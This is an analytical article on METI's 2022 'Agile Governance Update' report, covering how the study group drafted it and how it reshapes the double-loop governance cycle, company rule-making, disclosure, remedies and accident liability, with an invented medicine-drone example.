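# METI's 2022 "Agile Governance Update" report and its revisions to the agile governance model

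## The study group, its first two reports and how the third was written

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published *Agile Governance Update*, a report on the governance of new digital technology, on 8 August 2022. It is the third report in a series called Governance Innovation, after Ver.1 in July 2020 and Ver.2 in July 2021. The ministry's Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0 produced all three. They share the idea of agile governance, in which governments, companies and citizens agree on goals and then keep revising their rules, technology and organisation as conditions change, whereas older regulation would fix detailed duties in advance. The third report, the Update for short, restates the idea, describes a process for carrying it out and proposes incentives for doing so.

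METI set up the Study Group in 2019. In June of that year, Japan hosted a meeting of G20 trade and digital ministers, who declared a need for "governance innovation". METI says in The Living Library's *Governance Innovation ver.2* that this statement led it to form the group. Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, was the chair, and the constitutional lawyer George Shishido was the vice chair. The group had 13 members for the first report and 37 by January 2022, including professors of law and engineering, corporate lawyers, start-up founders and staff of NEC, Mercari and Airbnb. The list includes no consumer organisation, trade union or local government, which is odd for a model that rests on wide participation. None of the three reports has legal force. In a preface to Ver.1, Shishido called its main text strictly a summary of an internal government committee's discussion.

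### Why rules, markets and citizens each fall short

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for the society it hopes to build, in which closely linking digital and physical space supports economic growth and helps solve social problems. It is counted as the fifth stage of society, after hunting and gathering, farming, industry and information. It relies on cyber-physical systems, in which sensors collect data from the world, software analyses the data, and machines act on the result, often with no person in between. In the Update, METI's Study Group gives the example of a bank loan, which a cyber-physical system can refuse by itself, whereas in the information society a computer stored the borrower's history and a human made the decision.

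Such systems also connect to one another. Engineers call this a "system of systems" when independent systems work together and no single operator controls the whole. A travel service that combines trains, buses and taxis with separate identity checks and payment services is a small example, and a smart city would be a large one. It is hard to predict how the whole will behave or to determine who is at fault after an accident.

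The Study Group criticises traditional regulation, which it describes as dividing business by industry, prescribing conduct in detail, supervising it and punishing breaches. Detailed duties go out of date quickly, and companies now cross the boundaries between industries. Sensors supply plenty of real-time data, but no single method or indicator for monitoring suits every case. When an AI or a chain of linked systems causes harm, the authorities struggle to identify the responsible party. National rules are much less effective for services that cross borders. Responsibilities are also divided among ministries, so a combined travel service involves separate officials for transport, radio communication, payment and privacy. The underlying problem is that companies know far more about their technology than the state does.

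Customers often cannot find out how a service processes their data or judge how good it is, and where one company holds most of the users and the data, they may have nowhere else to go. This weakens market discipline, which depends on unhappy customers leaving. The group grants that ratings and reviews help to some extent. Citizens can vote, comment on draft rules, request official documents, hold shares or change what they buy, but the group considers the effect limited. Social media gives them a louder voice, but it does the same for people who have never used the service they are rating, and it shows everyone information that algorithms have selected or that someone has exaggerated for clicks.

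The group argues fairly persuasively that none of these mechanisms is enough on its own. Its claim that everything is speeding up has less support. The group offers a handful of examples, such as the spread of smartphones to more than 80% of the Japanese public within about 15 years of the first iPhone, but no measure of how fast rules in any field go out of date. If the information gap keeps officials from regulating a company well, it will also make it hard for them, and for customers and citizens, to check whether the company governs itself properly. Much of what the group proposed from 2020 on was meant to get companies to disclose enough for others to judge them.

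### The reports of 2020 and 2021

In Ver.1, subtitled *Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0*, METI (2020) made sixteen proposals, most of which follow a rule from drafting through monitoring to enforcement. Laws should state the value to protect, such as safety or fairness, and leave the method to companies, which the group calls goal-based regulation. Programmers cannot code directly from a goal in ordinary language, so companies, officials and others should together write non-binding guidelines and standards (soft law). Companies would then "comply and explain", meeting the legal goal in their own way and explaining how they did it. Enforcement should reflect the social impact of a company's conduct, and after an accident involving an unpredictable AI the state should reward cooperation with the investigation instead of pinning liability on one individual. The three purposes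 are governance for innovation (law should not block useful novelty), of innovation (someone must control its risks) and by innovation (new technology should help to govern). In January 2020, the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *I&J Referenced in Government of Japan Report on Governance Innovation* (2020) noted that an early version had already come out at an OECD conference.

Ver.2, *A Guide to Designing and Implementing Agile Governance*, added the claim that goals change. METI (2021) ranked happiness and liberty as ultimate goals, above values such as human rights and economic growth, which in turn sat above concrete objectives. It argued that technology keeps changing what these goals and values require. Privacy once meant that nobody peers into your private life, and now also includes the proper handling of your data. A goal-based law with a fixed goal would therefore not be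 enough. The group proposed a continuous cycle of analysing risks, setting goals, designing a system, running it and evaluating it, which it drew as a double loop. Companies, regulators, infrastructure operators, markets and communities should all run such cycles, and an overall design, "governance of governance", should settle which of them handles which risk. For that task the group wanted specialised public agencies open to experts and stakeholders from many fields.

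In its April 2021 slide deck *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION ver.2*, METI compared its Ver.2 report favorably with a 2018 World Economic Forum white paper on agile governance, which METI thought had not shown concretely how to implement the idea. Within months, METI received much the same criticism of Ver.2.

### A definition that changed on the way

The Update quotes a definition of governance and attributes it to Ver.2, but the wording differs from the definition in Ver.2's first chapter. There, METI defined governance as stakeholders designing and operating technical, organisational and social systems to keep risks acceptable in a society based on cyber-physical systems and to get the most benefit from those systems. The Japanese definition in the April 2021 METI deck also opens with cyber-physical systems. The Update's version omits them and refers only to risks "in a society" and benefit "from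 innovation".

This changes the substance of the definition, since Ver.2 lists the link to cyber-physical systems first among its features. Without that link, the definition covers almost anything new. Some examples in the Update rely on this broader scope, such as the 2018 law that made home-sharing explicitly legal in Japan, or a certification scheme for sharing services, neither of which depends on machines that act on their own. Yet the case for agile governance still relies heavily on the unpredictable behaviour, linked operators and unclear responsibility peculiar to cyber-physical systems, so the definition now covers more than the argument supports.

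The looser wording may just be a simplification. A few lines later the Update again refers to innovation "in cyber-physical systems", and nobody proposes a new definition in the minutes of the drafting meetings. But several members wanted to apply the model to the circular economy and decarbonisation, and the looser wording would suit them.

The Update also drops most of Ver.2's explanation of what makes a risk "acceptable", though it keeps the word. Ver.2 explains that exposing people to a risk needs justification in procedure (disclosure, consent, dialogue) as well as in substance (a small risk, a larger benefit, compensation). Those people include pedestrians in front of a driverless car and passers-by filmed by a security camera.

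### Three meetings

Work on the third report began on 1 September 2021. METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第14回 議事録* (2021), the minutes of that day's meeting, names the officials who spoke but not the members. Hiroki Habuka, the METI official who had led the Ver.1 project, said Ver.2 had been well received abroad, with about 11,000 views in the two weeks after the English draft came out and some thirty speaking engagements. For the new term, he proposed first a roadmap for putting the model into practice, then tools such as guidelines and standards.

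Chizuru Suga, the director of METI's Digital Economy Division, had already warned in opening remarks that agile governance could lead to the mass production of guidelines that nobody can enforce. To avoid this, Suga said, the group should connect it to regulatory reform, auditing and corporate governance. A member who favoured soft law agreed that it was weak and wanted binding law to supply certification and sanctions, so that companies would have a reason to practise agile governance and others could verify that they did. The Update's proposal on sanctions takes up this idea. Another member feared "agile governance wash", in which companies, as with greenwash, would advertise the method and do nothing of substance. That member proposed a set of criteria and standardised guidelines. The two concerns conflict, because a guideline against empty claims would add to the number of guidelines,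 and only checks with some legal consequence address both.

Much of the discussion was about how to make the model easier to understand. Members passed on complaints that Ver.2 was hard to follow. Company readers had asked what concrete benefit the model would bring them, and some believed they had to choose between binding law and soft law. The word "goal" was also a problem because business people use it differently, and "purpose" might work better. Members asked for case studies, including failures and how companies overcame them, for a plain guidebook for business, and for fewer foreign loanwords. One member said half a year was a long time to spend on a roadmap by start-up standards. Another insisted that a roadmap for agile governance must not itself follow a fixed sequence of stages.

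Two objections concerned substance rather than presentation. The first was about consent. Agile governance needs close monitoring of what happens to people, which will often involve personal data. Japanese practice has mostly relied on consent to a stated purpose, but under agile governance the purpose may change later. People would have to agree in advance to unspecified uses, and one member thought they would do so only if they trusted the whole arrangement to work. The Update mentions "substantive agreement to privacy policies" as something to watch but goes no further. The second objection came from a member who works on the security of cars and aircraft. He or she argued that if rules change too often, engineers and ordinary people will spend their energy keeping up and lose sight of the happiness that the rules are meant to serve.

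By 17 November, according to METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第15回 議事録* (2021), the plan had shrunk to an interim summary, which Habuka said would outline the earlier reports and map current government projects onto that outline. Members reported that companies doubted whether the government would really change quickly, and that Ver.2 had not interested some of them because it covered too little of how to organise a company. The name was also a problem, because software developers confuse agile governance with agile development, and "governance" suggests one side that rules and another that obeys. One member asked whether some fields, such as decentralised finance, might do better if nobody tried to govern them. Yanagawa closed by asking for separate messages to government and to business, and for thought about the order of reforms, since changing one institution tends to require changing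 several others, which stalls reform.

The draft that the group discussed on 12 January 2022 had a Japanese title meaning "Outline and Current State of Agile Governance". The title no longer included the word "roadmap", which had been in the title of the November planning paper, and the published text contains no timetable. The final version reflects several requests recorded in METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第16回 議事録* (2022). The draft cited the economist Joseph Schumpeter on "creative destruction", and a member asked for his "new combinations" to be added because Society 5.0 would produce so many of them. The first section now mentions them. Another member pointed out that the law is part of a company's external environment, and the final text includes regulation among the conditions to keep under review.

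Members also asked for more on cooperation, since nobody in a system of systems can command the rest. Habuka asked what would make the parties cooperate. The answer in the meeting's written chat was to appeal to their self-interest, by designing incentives so that cooperating benefits them or refusing leaves them worse off. How far this helps ordinary people is uncertain. One member doubted that any organisation or lay delegate could reliably speak for the majority of consumers when their values differ so much. Another expected corporate legal departments to read the report but most chief executives not to.

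The Update only partly met the call for practical cases. Most of its many boxed examples describe laws, standards and public schemes. Its examples of corporate failure, including Sidewalk Labs' abandoned smart city in Toronto and IBM's use of Flickr photographs for facial recognition, show companies losing public trust. Several members had asked for an example that followed a company through the agile cycle from start to finish, but the Update has none.

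The Update is dated 31 January 2022. METI opened the draft for public comment on 3 March, planning to close comments at the end of April, and released the revised text, Ver.3.1, on 8 August. The revised text kept the January date, which therefore does not indicate when METI settled the final wording. The credits list Habuka, by then METI's deputy director for global digital governance, as lead author.

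METI said in its August announcement, *Report "Agile Governance Update" Compiled* (2022), that readers around the world had responded very positively and had asked for a commentary on the first two reports and for details of the process. The minutes give a less flattering account of these requests. The report has three stated aims, one for each part, that address the requests directly: to clarify the overall idea of agile governance, to outline the process of carrying it out, and to present institutions and incentives for it, with specific examples.

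## The governance cycle as restated in 2022

The Update keeps the model of Ver.2, which already had the double loop, a six-part cycle, the ranking of goals and Governance of Governance. In its summary slides of September 2022, *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要*, METI credits Ver.2 with proposing agile governance. In the Update, the Study Group summed up the model in three elements, changed the order of the steps and added passages that members or the public had asked for.

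### Actors, method and structure

In the Update, METI names three elements of agile governance: many stakeholders take part, they use an agile method, and they work within a layered structure. In a talk on the model, Habuka described traditional governance as vertical, with the government on top, whereas agile governance would put companies, individuals, communities and the government side by side.

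Companies have the central role because they supply the products and services. The group wants them to define their own mission and values, help to write and monitor rules, and explain to others how they govern themselves. A diagram in the English text labels this a move "from rule-taker to rule-maker". The government moves from setting rules to facilitating. It brings the parties together, gives companies incentives to monitor themselves and share information, and builds the shared infrastructure of trust. Individuals and communities should seek out good information, understand how different values affect one another, and make their own values and judgements known. This is a lot to expect of someone who only uses a service, and METI attaches no decision-making power to the role.

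The layers are those of a digital service. The base consists of systems that every sector can use, such as digital identity, payments and registries of basic data, together with general rules on competition, privacy and security. Shared systems and rules for particular sectors and functions come next, and individual services in transport, health care or finance sit on top. A travel company can then use a common identity check (a "trust anchor", in the group's terms) instead of building its own. In the summary of Ver.2, METI had used "layers" to mean companies, regulation, public infrastructure, markets and communities, each with its own cycle. The Update still uses that older sense in places, which makes the third element harder to define than the other two.

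### What each loop revises

The cycle starts with two linked tasks: analysing conditions and risks, and setting goals. An actor then designs a governance system, which consists of technology, rules, organisation and the ways they affect one another. The actor runs the system, tells outsiders the goals and how the system is performing, and evaluates the results.

In the inner loop, the actor asks whether the system has met the original goals. If it has not, the actor redesigns the system but keeps the goals. In the outer loop, the actor asks whether the goals still make sense, since conditions or risks may have changed even while the system was meeting every target. Ver.2 notes that a change in conditions does not always call for new goals. In a 2021 analysis of Ver.2, Hiroshi Nakagawa, a computer scientist on the Study Group, highlighted that agile governance can change how a rule applies,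 and sometimes even the goal behind it, depending on the evaluation.

METI equates the inner loop with plan-do-check-act, a routine many companies use to improve their operations. Habuka said the group placed a larger loop around it because, in a digital society, a company that only improves its performance against fixed goals will miss changes in its environment, its risks and the goals themselves. But a well-run management system already has something like an outer loop. ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security and METI's own example of reanalysis, requires regular risk assessments, attention to outside changes and updated objectives. Agile governance differs more in how much it involves outsiders, who should see the goals, take part in the evaluation and run cycles of their own.

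According to METI's minutes of September 2021, the prototype for the double loop was an engineering idea from the DEOS (Dependability Engineering for Open Systems) association, which works on keeping systems dependable while they and their surroundings change. The discussion then turned to what the outer loop needs in practice. Somebody has to notice the change. Designers often know beforehand which events would force a redesign, so they could record those events and watch for them, for instance with D-Case, a DEOS tool for documenting why a system is dependable. Redesigning from scratch is hard, so the original design should be easy to alter. The discussion also raised the question of who responds first if a newly connected system makes the whole unsafe. In the chapter on the process, METI asks actors to revisit goals and risks periodically or when conditions require it, and to share news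 of changes quickly, but it does not specify warning signs or who should respond first.

### Six steps, with a drone service as illustration

The Update's fourth chapter describes the cycle in six steps. Ver.2 began with conditions and risks, and covered Governance of Governance in a separate section after the roles of companies, regulators and others. The Update begins with goals, makes Governance of Governance the second step and explains risk analysis at the end, although METI says that goal setting depends on it. METI acknowledges in a footnote that people will move back and forth between steps in practice. The drone service that follows, which carries medicine to mountain villages, is an invented example.

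**Goal setting.** The actors identify everyone with a stake, list the good and bad effects on each, and decide how to balance them. For the drones, the stakeholders would include patients, pharmacies, residents under the route, the aircraft maker, the aviation regulator and an insurer. Patients would get their medicine sooner, while residents would face noise, cameras and the chance of a crash. The actors might settle on delivery within an hour, at no greater risk to people on the ground than a van would pose.

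**Governance of Governance** involves deciding which risks to leave to companies, which to regulate and which to handle through shared infrastructure. In METI's sample division, the law sets the level of the goal, companies choose the method, markets and citizens keep assessing the companies, and the public and private sectors jointly build the infrastructure that all of them need. Where an accident could be catastrophic, as at a nuclear power plant, the law may prescribe details. It may also work indirectly, by guaranteeing disclosure and real choice. The Japanese text of METI (2022) includes an example that the English version omits, a right to repair products, which would make trade fairer and encourage a circular economy.

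In the drone case, a statute could fix the tolerable risk to people on the ground, and the operator could choose its aircraft and routes. Residents and insurers could review the operator's record, and the state and operators could build a common system for identifying aircraft in flight. METI wants discussions of such arrangements to be neutral but expects companies to lead them, since they know most about the technology. In Ver.2, the group had wanted specialised public agencies to lead them. On organisational design, the Update still calls for cross-industry government bodies, such as the digital competition headquarters set up in Japan's Cabinet in 2019.

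**Design of technology, rules and organisation.** The operator could fit parachutes and use software that blurs faces before a camera stores the images. In METI's model, rules range from internal company rules, through contracts, standards and certification, to statutes and civil liability. The operator might set its own wind limit, agree delivery terms with patients and seek certification for its aircraft.

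METI also wants legal departments to help design rules as well as review contracts, which responds to a complaint at the September meeting about lawyers whose advice stops at "there is a risk". It wants staff to be able to speak up without fear of retaliation, so that a technician who reports a bad battery does not have to worry about the next appraisal. METI's main example of governance by technology is less convincing. It says that smart contracts, programs that execute a sale on a blockchain, prevent a seller from handing over goods without being paid. But a program cannot verify on its own that a parcel reached the village, so someone still has to confirm the delivery.

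**Operation.** Each actor monitors its system, discloses how it works and offers remedies to people it harms. In the Japanese text, actors should monitor "on their own responsibility", a phrase missing from the English. The drone operator would track wind, battery charge and position in real time, report its incidents publicly and handle complaints.

**Assessment.** The stakeholders then compare the results with the original goals. If the records show too many hard landings in gusty weather, for example, the operator lowers its wind limit and checks again some months later. This is the inner loop, because the safety goal has stayed the same.

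**Reanalysis of risks and goals.** Now a second operator starts flying in the same valley. Both companies meet their own targets, but nobody has set a goal for collisions between the two fleets, or for total noise in a village with forty flights overhead each day. Neither company can fix this by improving its own aircraft. The parties have to revise the goals and revisit the division of tasks, perhaps by giving traffic control to a shared body. Villagers would probably notice the problem first, but METI does not say in this chapter who can insist on reopening the goals.

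### From the January minutes into the text

These chapters reflect three requests recorded in METI's minutes of 12 January 2022. The first was to count the law among a company's external conditions. The Update does this in its account of the outer loop, and the Japanese version does it again under the sixth step. This was more a clarification than a new idea, since Ver.2 had already listed changes to rules among the conditions to analyse. In practice, it means that a company should respond to a new statute by re-examining its goals as well as checking its compliance.

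Members also worried that the diagram, which they nicknamed the snail, seemed to show a single company going round a loop. The draft had said only that there was no restriction on who the actor was. A member suggested saying outright that every actor runs the loop at the same time, and the chapter now opens with almost those words, though the diagram still shows one snail. Another member suggested going further and treating an industry or problem area as the unit instead of a single organisation, because organisations affect one another too much to govern separately. The drone valley is an example of this, but the Update still mainly describes individual actors.

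The third request was for the section on Governance of Governance to stress cooperation between equals. The final version describes separate governance systems that work together "like cogs". The Japanese text also calls for mechanisms to coordinate self-governing actors, in both the public and private sectors, so that society as a whole keeps a good balance between innovation and risk. METI also added to its account of stakeholder roles that companies may need to cooperate with other companies, and ministries with other ministries. One member hoped, more modestly, that even where cooperation fails, as it often did during the pandemic, actors who run the cycle would leave evidence that others can check. The Update partly reflects this idea in its advice to record the results of monitoring.

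### The consultation and the hierarchy of goals

The public consultation on the draft closed on 28 April 2022. METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.3* (2022), released with the final text, summarises twelve comments without naming the commenters, gives the ministry's reply to each and lists eight main changes.

Most of the changes are small. One commenter pointed out that the photographers had licensed the Flickr photographs IBM used, but that their licence could not settle the privacy rights of the people pictured, so METI added a footnote saying that the legal basis was itself debatable. The draft had defined privacy only as the proper management of personal data, with or without the person's consent, and METI added the rival view, which centres on informed consent. It reworded a passage on helping citizens find reliable information, gave individuals a more active role in the diagram of stakeholders,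 spelled out what "system" covers, and clarified the heading of a box on priority fields. It also corrected a sentence that had said the role of law and sanctions was not to impose specific duties.

The largest change is a new note on the hierarchy of goals. A commenter had found the section on goal setting confusing and wanted METI to limit its scope. The commenter thought the agile cycle should exclude questions such as what the right to privacy contains or what Society 5.0 ought to be.

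METI did not exclude them. It explained that goals change at different speeds depending on how many people have a stake in them. Everyone in Japan has a stake in the values that the Constitution supports, so those values develop over a very long time through wide deliberation, and agile governance would not change them rapidly. It moves quickly at lower levels, where a limited group works out how to realise a value in a particular service. The note's example is an autonomous drone system. The people involved can run their cycle in a short time, and the broad value of well-being takes the concrete form of access to necessary goods wherever a person lives. On this account, agile governance continues existing institutions rather than opposing them.

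This improves on the draft because it answers the fear that a company could put basic rights up for revision every quarter. But the note also says that values a small group has formed by trial and error will spread more easily to larger groups, and METI expects them to alter or add to the higher values more often than they do now. METI sees this as a way for the people's will to shape the whole system. But if drone operators and a few villages settle on a loose standard for aerial filming, and other places copy it, the national understanding of privacy may shift although most of the people affected took no part. The note describes no vote or review at the point where a local practice becomes a general value.

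Ver.2 described the ultimate goal as a state in which people can choose the technological influences under which they pursue happiness. In a related comment about liberty, a commenter argued that freedom from surveillance and interference matters more than ever and objected to any retreat from it. METI denied that it intended one. It argued that few people can now live untouched by technology, so protecting only that freedom could leave self-determination empty, and that people who want to limit or shut out technology could still choose to do so. METI did not explain how they could do that under a flight path or in front of a street camera.

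### Companies as designers of rules

The sharpest objection was to the role of companies. One commenter called it unacceptable to make companies designers of rules while communities and individuals remained mere evaluators. They added that the proposal might violate Article 41 of the Constitution, which makes the Diet (Japan's parliament) the state's only law-making body. They also said that a government that becomes a facilitator may be abandoning its job. Another objection was that only large companies have the knowledge and staff to design rules, so the argument could imply that global platforms are the most suitable designers.

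METI replied that companies should be at the centre of agile governance, including rule design, because they hold most of the information needed to design and run governance systems. It pointed out that individuals were to be participants as well as evaluators, and changed the diagram to show this. Its only response on the Constitution was that the report was not meant to alter the basic structure of democracy and did not conflict with Article 41. It answered the worry about platforms by saying that companies of every size should be able to act as rule designers, with the help of necessary regulation and of guidelines that many stakeholders have discussed.

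METI is probably right on the narrow legal point. Company rules, contracts and voluntary standards are not statutes, and the law still sets the level of the goal in METI's sample division of tasks. But if a statute sets that level vaguely, for example by requiring drones to be "safe", and a guideline decides how much risk villagers must bear, the people who draft the guideline have made the political choice. METI's reply does not address this case. The diagram's new wording gives individuals a better title, but nothing in the text increases their power over the draft.

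The reply about platforms is weaker still. Guidelines that help a small company follow rules do little to help it write them. A large platform can send lawyers and engineers to every drafting meeting, and it holds the data that other participants would need to contradict it. The Study Group knew of this danger, because a participant had raised it in the written chat of the January meeting. That participant favoured cooperation out of self-interest but warned that it could turn into the private capture of rules, which the participant associated with the United States. As a partial remedy, a third commenter proposed that companies should have to be much more transparent as their part in rule-making grows. METI thanked the commenter and said it would bear the point in mind for future policy.

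## Trust, accountability and remedies

Because agile governance leaves much of the method to companies, other people need a way to rely on a company's system without examining it every time. For example, the villagers under a drone route and the pharmacy that books the delivery cannot inspect the aircraft's software before each flight. In the Update, METI relies on trust anchors, such as the common identity check, to meet this need.

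If ten companies in a combined travel service each vetted the other nine, they would make ninety checks. With shared identity and payment functions, each company would have to qualify only once, when it joins. Base registries, the state's reference records of people, companies, land, buildings and qualifications, likewise reduce the work of verifying basic facts. In December 2021 the Cabinet approved a plan to build these registries, create common identifiers and improve data links in fields such as health care, education and farming.

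METI claims that each participant gains most when all of them build this base together, but gives no evidence. An anchor also provides assurance for only one part of a service, and a verified identity does not show that the whole service is safe or fair. According to METI's minutes of November 2021, a member said that society must also come to trust the system of systems itself. A common identity service could also fail and stop every service that depends on it. *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), the Study Group's sequel to the Update, notes that outages of large platforms' basic software and communication tools have disrupted companies and individuals in Japan several times in recent years.

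### Choosing a check

For everything else, people have to choose a way of checking, and METI suggests three questions. The first is whether they need to trust the information or the process behind it. The second is how strong that trust must be, and so whether the company's own declaration is enough or a cross-check or outside assessment is needed. The third is what would secure that trust, with options ranging from voluntary checks and peer review through audits to certification, ratings and statements by users.

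Two Japanese schemes differ widely in who assesses services. Government agencies in principle buy cloud services only from an approved list, and only auditors registered with the programme may examine services that apply for listing. The Sharing Economy Association certifies sharing services against rules it wrote based on government guidelines. METI calls this a third-party assessment, although the association consists of companies that provide such services.

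METI gives no rule for matching the strength of a check to the size of the risk. In November 2021, members had said that soft law needs people who can evaluate a company's methods, and that planners tend to overlook the need to train them. One member also suggested developing ways to judge AI systems from the outside, as Europe was discussing, because nobody can fully guarantee how they work internally.

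### Disclosure and explanation

All of these checks depend on what the company discloses. In the Update, accountability means disclosing how a system works and discussing it with the people it affects. METI asks companies to decide what to tell whom, for example about their algorithms, and to weigh disclosure against privacy, intellectual property and trade secrets. It does not explain how to strike that balance, but it cites an EU regulation that offers one answer by requiring online platforms to disclose the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. A seller can then learn why its goods rank low without the platform revealing its whole algorithm to rivals.

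One member had warned that companies publish only the minimum because they think disclosing something exempts them from further responsibility. The member wanted dialogue added, and the Update has a section on it.

Under Japan's Corporate Governance Code, listed companies either follow a principle or explain why they do not ("comply or explain"). METI argues that many companies comply only formally to avoid explaining. It cites survey figures from May 2018, in which 50% of responding companies were considering complying as far as possible rather than explaining, and 28% said they complied only formally, with some measures not yet really in place. METI therefore wants "comply and explain", as it did in Ver.1. Companies would declare their own commitments on each goal and then report on them publicly.

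The 28% figure is good evidence, since these companies admitted to hollow compliance and others may have kept quiet about theirs. The 50% figure is much weaker, because a company that would rather comply than explain may simply intend to comply. Companies can also easily write empty explanations, so the new formula helps only if somebody can challenge them. METI adds that several empirical studies found a positive correlation between fuller disclosure and company value. But prosperous companies can also afford better reports, so the correlation does not show that disclosure raises a company's value.

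The Act on Enhancing Transparency and Fairness on Specified Digital Platforms, in effect since 2021, gives outsiders a way to challenge a platform's account of itself. A regulated platform discloses its trading conditions, sets up its own procedures for fair dealing and sends a self-assessment to the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry. The minister reviews the platform's operation, hears from its business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. If an app store reported that it handled complaints well, for instance, developers could tell the minister about complaints it had ignored. The first review took place in December 2022.

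The last step is softer because platforms are, in METI's words, "required to voluntarily work towards" greater transparency and fairness, so most of the pressure comes from publicity. METI later reported in Ver.4 that Study Group members had doubts about reputation as a deterrent. It may not work where the market knows much less than the company or where the company is brazen, and its effect depends on how the press covers the story.

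### Complaints, courts and accident data

When a system harms someone, METI expects the people who run it to offer access to a quick and fair remedy. The routes are the provider's own complaint handling, alternative dispute resolution by a neutral third party, and the courts, all preferably online. Japan was already moving dispute resolution online before METI released the final text. According to Ver.4, the Ministry of Justice adopted an action plan for online dispute resolution in March 2022. In May, an amendment to the Code of Civil Procedure, due to take full effect by the end of fiscal 2025, provided for online filing and wider use of web conferences in hearings.

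Online filing makes it cheaper to start a claim, but it does not give the claimant the company's flight logs, and members warned that people may still abandon a case because of the cost. Ver.4 also addresses a gap in the Update, which had not specified who could insist on reopening a decision. It says that people who believe a company or agency unfairly excluded them should have a right to demand a part in future proceedings, with help from the courts. In return, companies may begin with the stakeholders they consider relevant. This safeguard works only if the excluded villagers find out about the decision and go to court.

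To learn from accidents across many companies, METI proposes an information hub that collects reliable data on accidents and near misses. The state could require service providers to take out insurance and have the insurers pool their accident data, or a certification body could make data sharing a condition of its certificate. Insurance would also help to pay victims and make companies less inclined to avoid every risk. The Digital Principles likewise aim to combine liability with insurance. However, an insurer mainly learns of accidents that lead to claims, so its records would not include a near miss, such as a drone almost hitting a child, unless the operator had to report it.

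### The bargain after an accident

METI's boldest proposal concerns sanctions and damages, which under present law depend largely on whether a company broke a specific duty. METI argues that this makes it safest for a company to follow the rules formally and do nothing more about risk. Punishing the person operating a machine may not help much either. In Ver.4, METI cites research suggesting that attention can slip when a machine does most of the work, and that even trained baggage screeners may miss dangerous items that appear very rarely. Yet in March 2020 the Yokohama District Court convicted a driver who had become very drowsy while using a driver-assistance system, before a crash that caused death and injury. METI reads the judgment as based on a duty to stop driving.

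Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University and a member of the Study Group, has worked closely on developing an alternative. In a 2017 book on privacy in criminal procedure, which METI cites, Inatani envisaged law evolving alongside science and technology through deliberation at many levels. A 2018 article by Inatani covered American deferred prosecution agreements, under which the prosecutor suspends the case while the company admits the facts, cooperates, compensates victims and reforms itself. At the November 2021 meeting, Inatani presented the work of a separate group on systems of systems. That group was comparing negligence with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and ordinary prosecution with deferred prosecution.

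The scheme in the Update makes everyone associated with an accident, such as a medicine drone falling and breaking a villager's leg, strictly liable under criminal law. What happens next depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and how they respond.

If a gust brought it down, and gusts were a foreseeable risk, the operator must hand over its information and compensate the villager. The operator must pay even if it took every sensible precaution. The case closes once it has done both.

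If the drone fell because another company's new traffic-control software interacted with the autopilot in a way nobody could have foreseen, the operator owes no compensation, and a public fund pays the villager. The operator has to provide information, cooperate with an accident investigation committee and promise to improve both the aircraft and its own organisation. In exchange, prosecutors defer prosecution, and the case closes after the operator makes the improvements. The traffic-control company is also associated with the accident, so it would face the same choice. The government then reconsiders its rules and certification criteria, and the next crash of this kind counts as a foreseeable risk.

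An operator that hides its flight log, refuses to pay what it owes or breaks its promise faces prosecution, heavy fines and penalties such as the loss of its certificate.

### Why strict liability, and where it stops

The Update is unclear about whether it means civil or criminal strict liability, since its argument concerns costs and compensation but its first step concerns crime. In Ver.4, civil strict liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause, while criminal law would mainly deter them from lying or refusing to improve.

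The civil half rests on an economic argument. Suppose crashes cost villagers 10 million yen a year, and parachutes costing 3 million would cut this to 5 million. Under strict liability, the operator must pay for all the harm, so it will buy the parachutes because its total cost falls from 10 million to 8 million. It will turn down a further device that costs 4 million and prevents only 2 million of harm. The court doesn't need to know these figures, whereas under negligence it has to decide which precautions were reasonable. Strict liability also makes the operator pay more as additional flights cause more crashes, while under negligence an operator that meets the court's standard owes nothing for the remaining crashes, however often it flies.

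METI acknowledges that liability works only if the company can pay and can price the risk. Small companies may go bankrupt, and METI cites evidence that even listed Japanese companies are averse to risk. METI therefore wants insurance with premiums based on each company's actual level of risk. Ver.4 exempts "unknown unknowns" from liability because nobody can price a danger that no one has imagined. A company remains liable for risks it knows about but cannot yet control.

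Ordinary insurance would not cover the exempt cases well, because there are no statistics on them. METI suggests a pool run by private insurers, state reinsurance like Japan's for earthquakes, or direct payments by the state. Without one of these, the villager in the second case gets nothing. If public money is used, taxpayers carry part of the risk of a commercial service while its owners keep the profit. METI justifies this on the grounds that innovation benefits society, though the villager did not choose to live under the route.

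### Who decides what was foreseeable

Companies have an incentive to influence which risks count as foreseen, because the definition can affect their liability. A commenter in the public consultation warned that companies with too much say over this definition could unduly limit their own liability, and asked for a neutral and objective way to set it. METI thanked the commenter and promised to bear the point in mind.

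Ver.4 contains a better answer, under which a company would escape liability only by proving that it had searched properly for risks and still could not have recognised the one at issue. Its proof would be judged against criteria from an independent certification body or a standards organisation. This removes the incentive not to look for risks, but it moves the commenter's problem to the bodies that write the criteria, where large companies have the same advantage as in drafting guidelines. METI does list the certifiers' independence and funding sources as matters to consider.

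The exemption can also discourage companies from looking for more risks than the standard requires, a problem Ver.4 does not resolve. A company that searches only as hard as required is exempt from liability for whatever it misses. If it searches harder and finds another danger, it becomes liable for that danger. It can then try to prevent the harm, but not knowing would often have been cheaper. METI hopes that companies will keep turning unknown risks into known ones, but the standard itself would have to keep rising for that to happen.

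METI recognises the related danger that a company might know of a problem and report falsely to win the exemption. Deferred prosecution is meant to deter this, but Japan lacks much of what makes it work in the United States. METI cites a 2022 article by Inatani in warning that copying only the bargain between company and prosecutor would fail. American companies cooperate because criminal liability is broad, fines can be very large, whistleblowers receive rewards and prosecutors publish what they expect. American courts can fine a company up to twice its gain or the loss it caused. In 2023 Japan raised its maximum corporate fine for bribing foreign officials from 300 million to 1 billion yen, an amount a large company could still afford.

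METI cites the general rise in total American corporate fines since 2003 as evidence that such agreements work. The rise may mean that prosecutors collect more money, but it does not show that companies commit fewer crimes, let alone have fewer accidents. Bribery also differs from a software failure because somebody in the company usually knows about the bribe.

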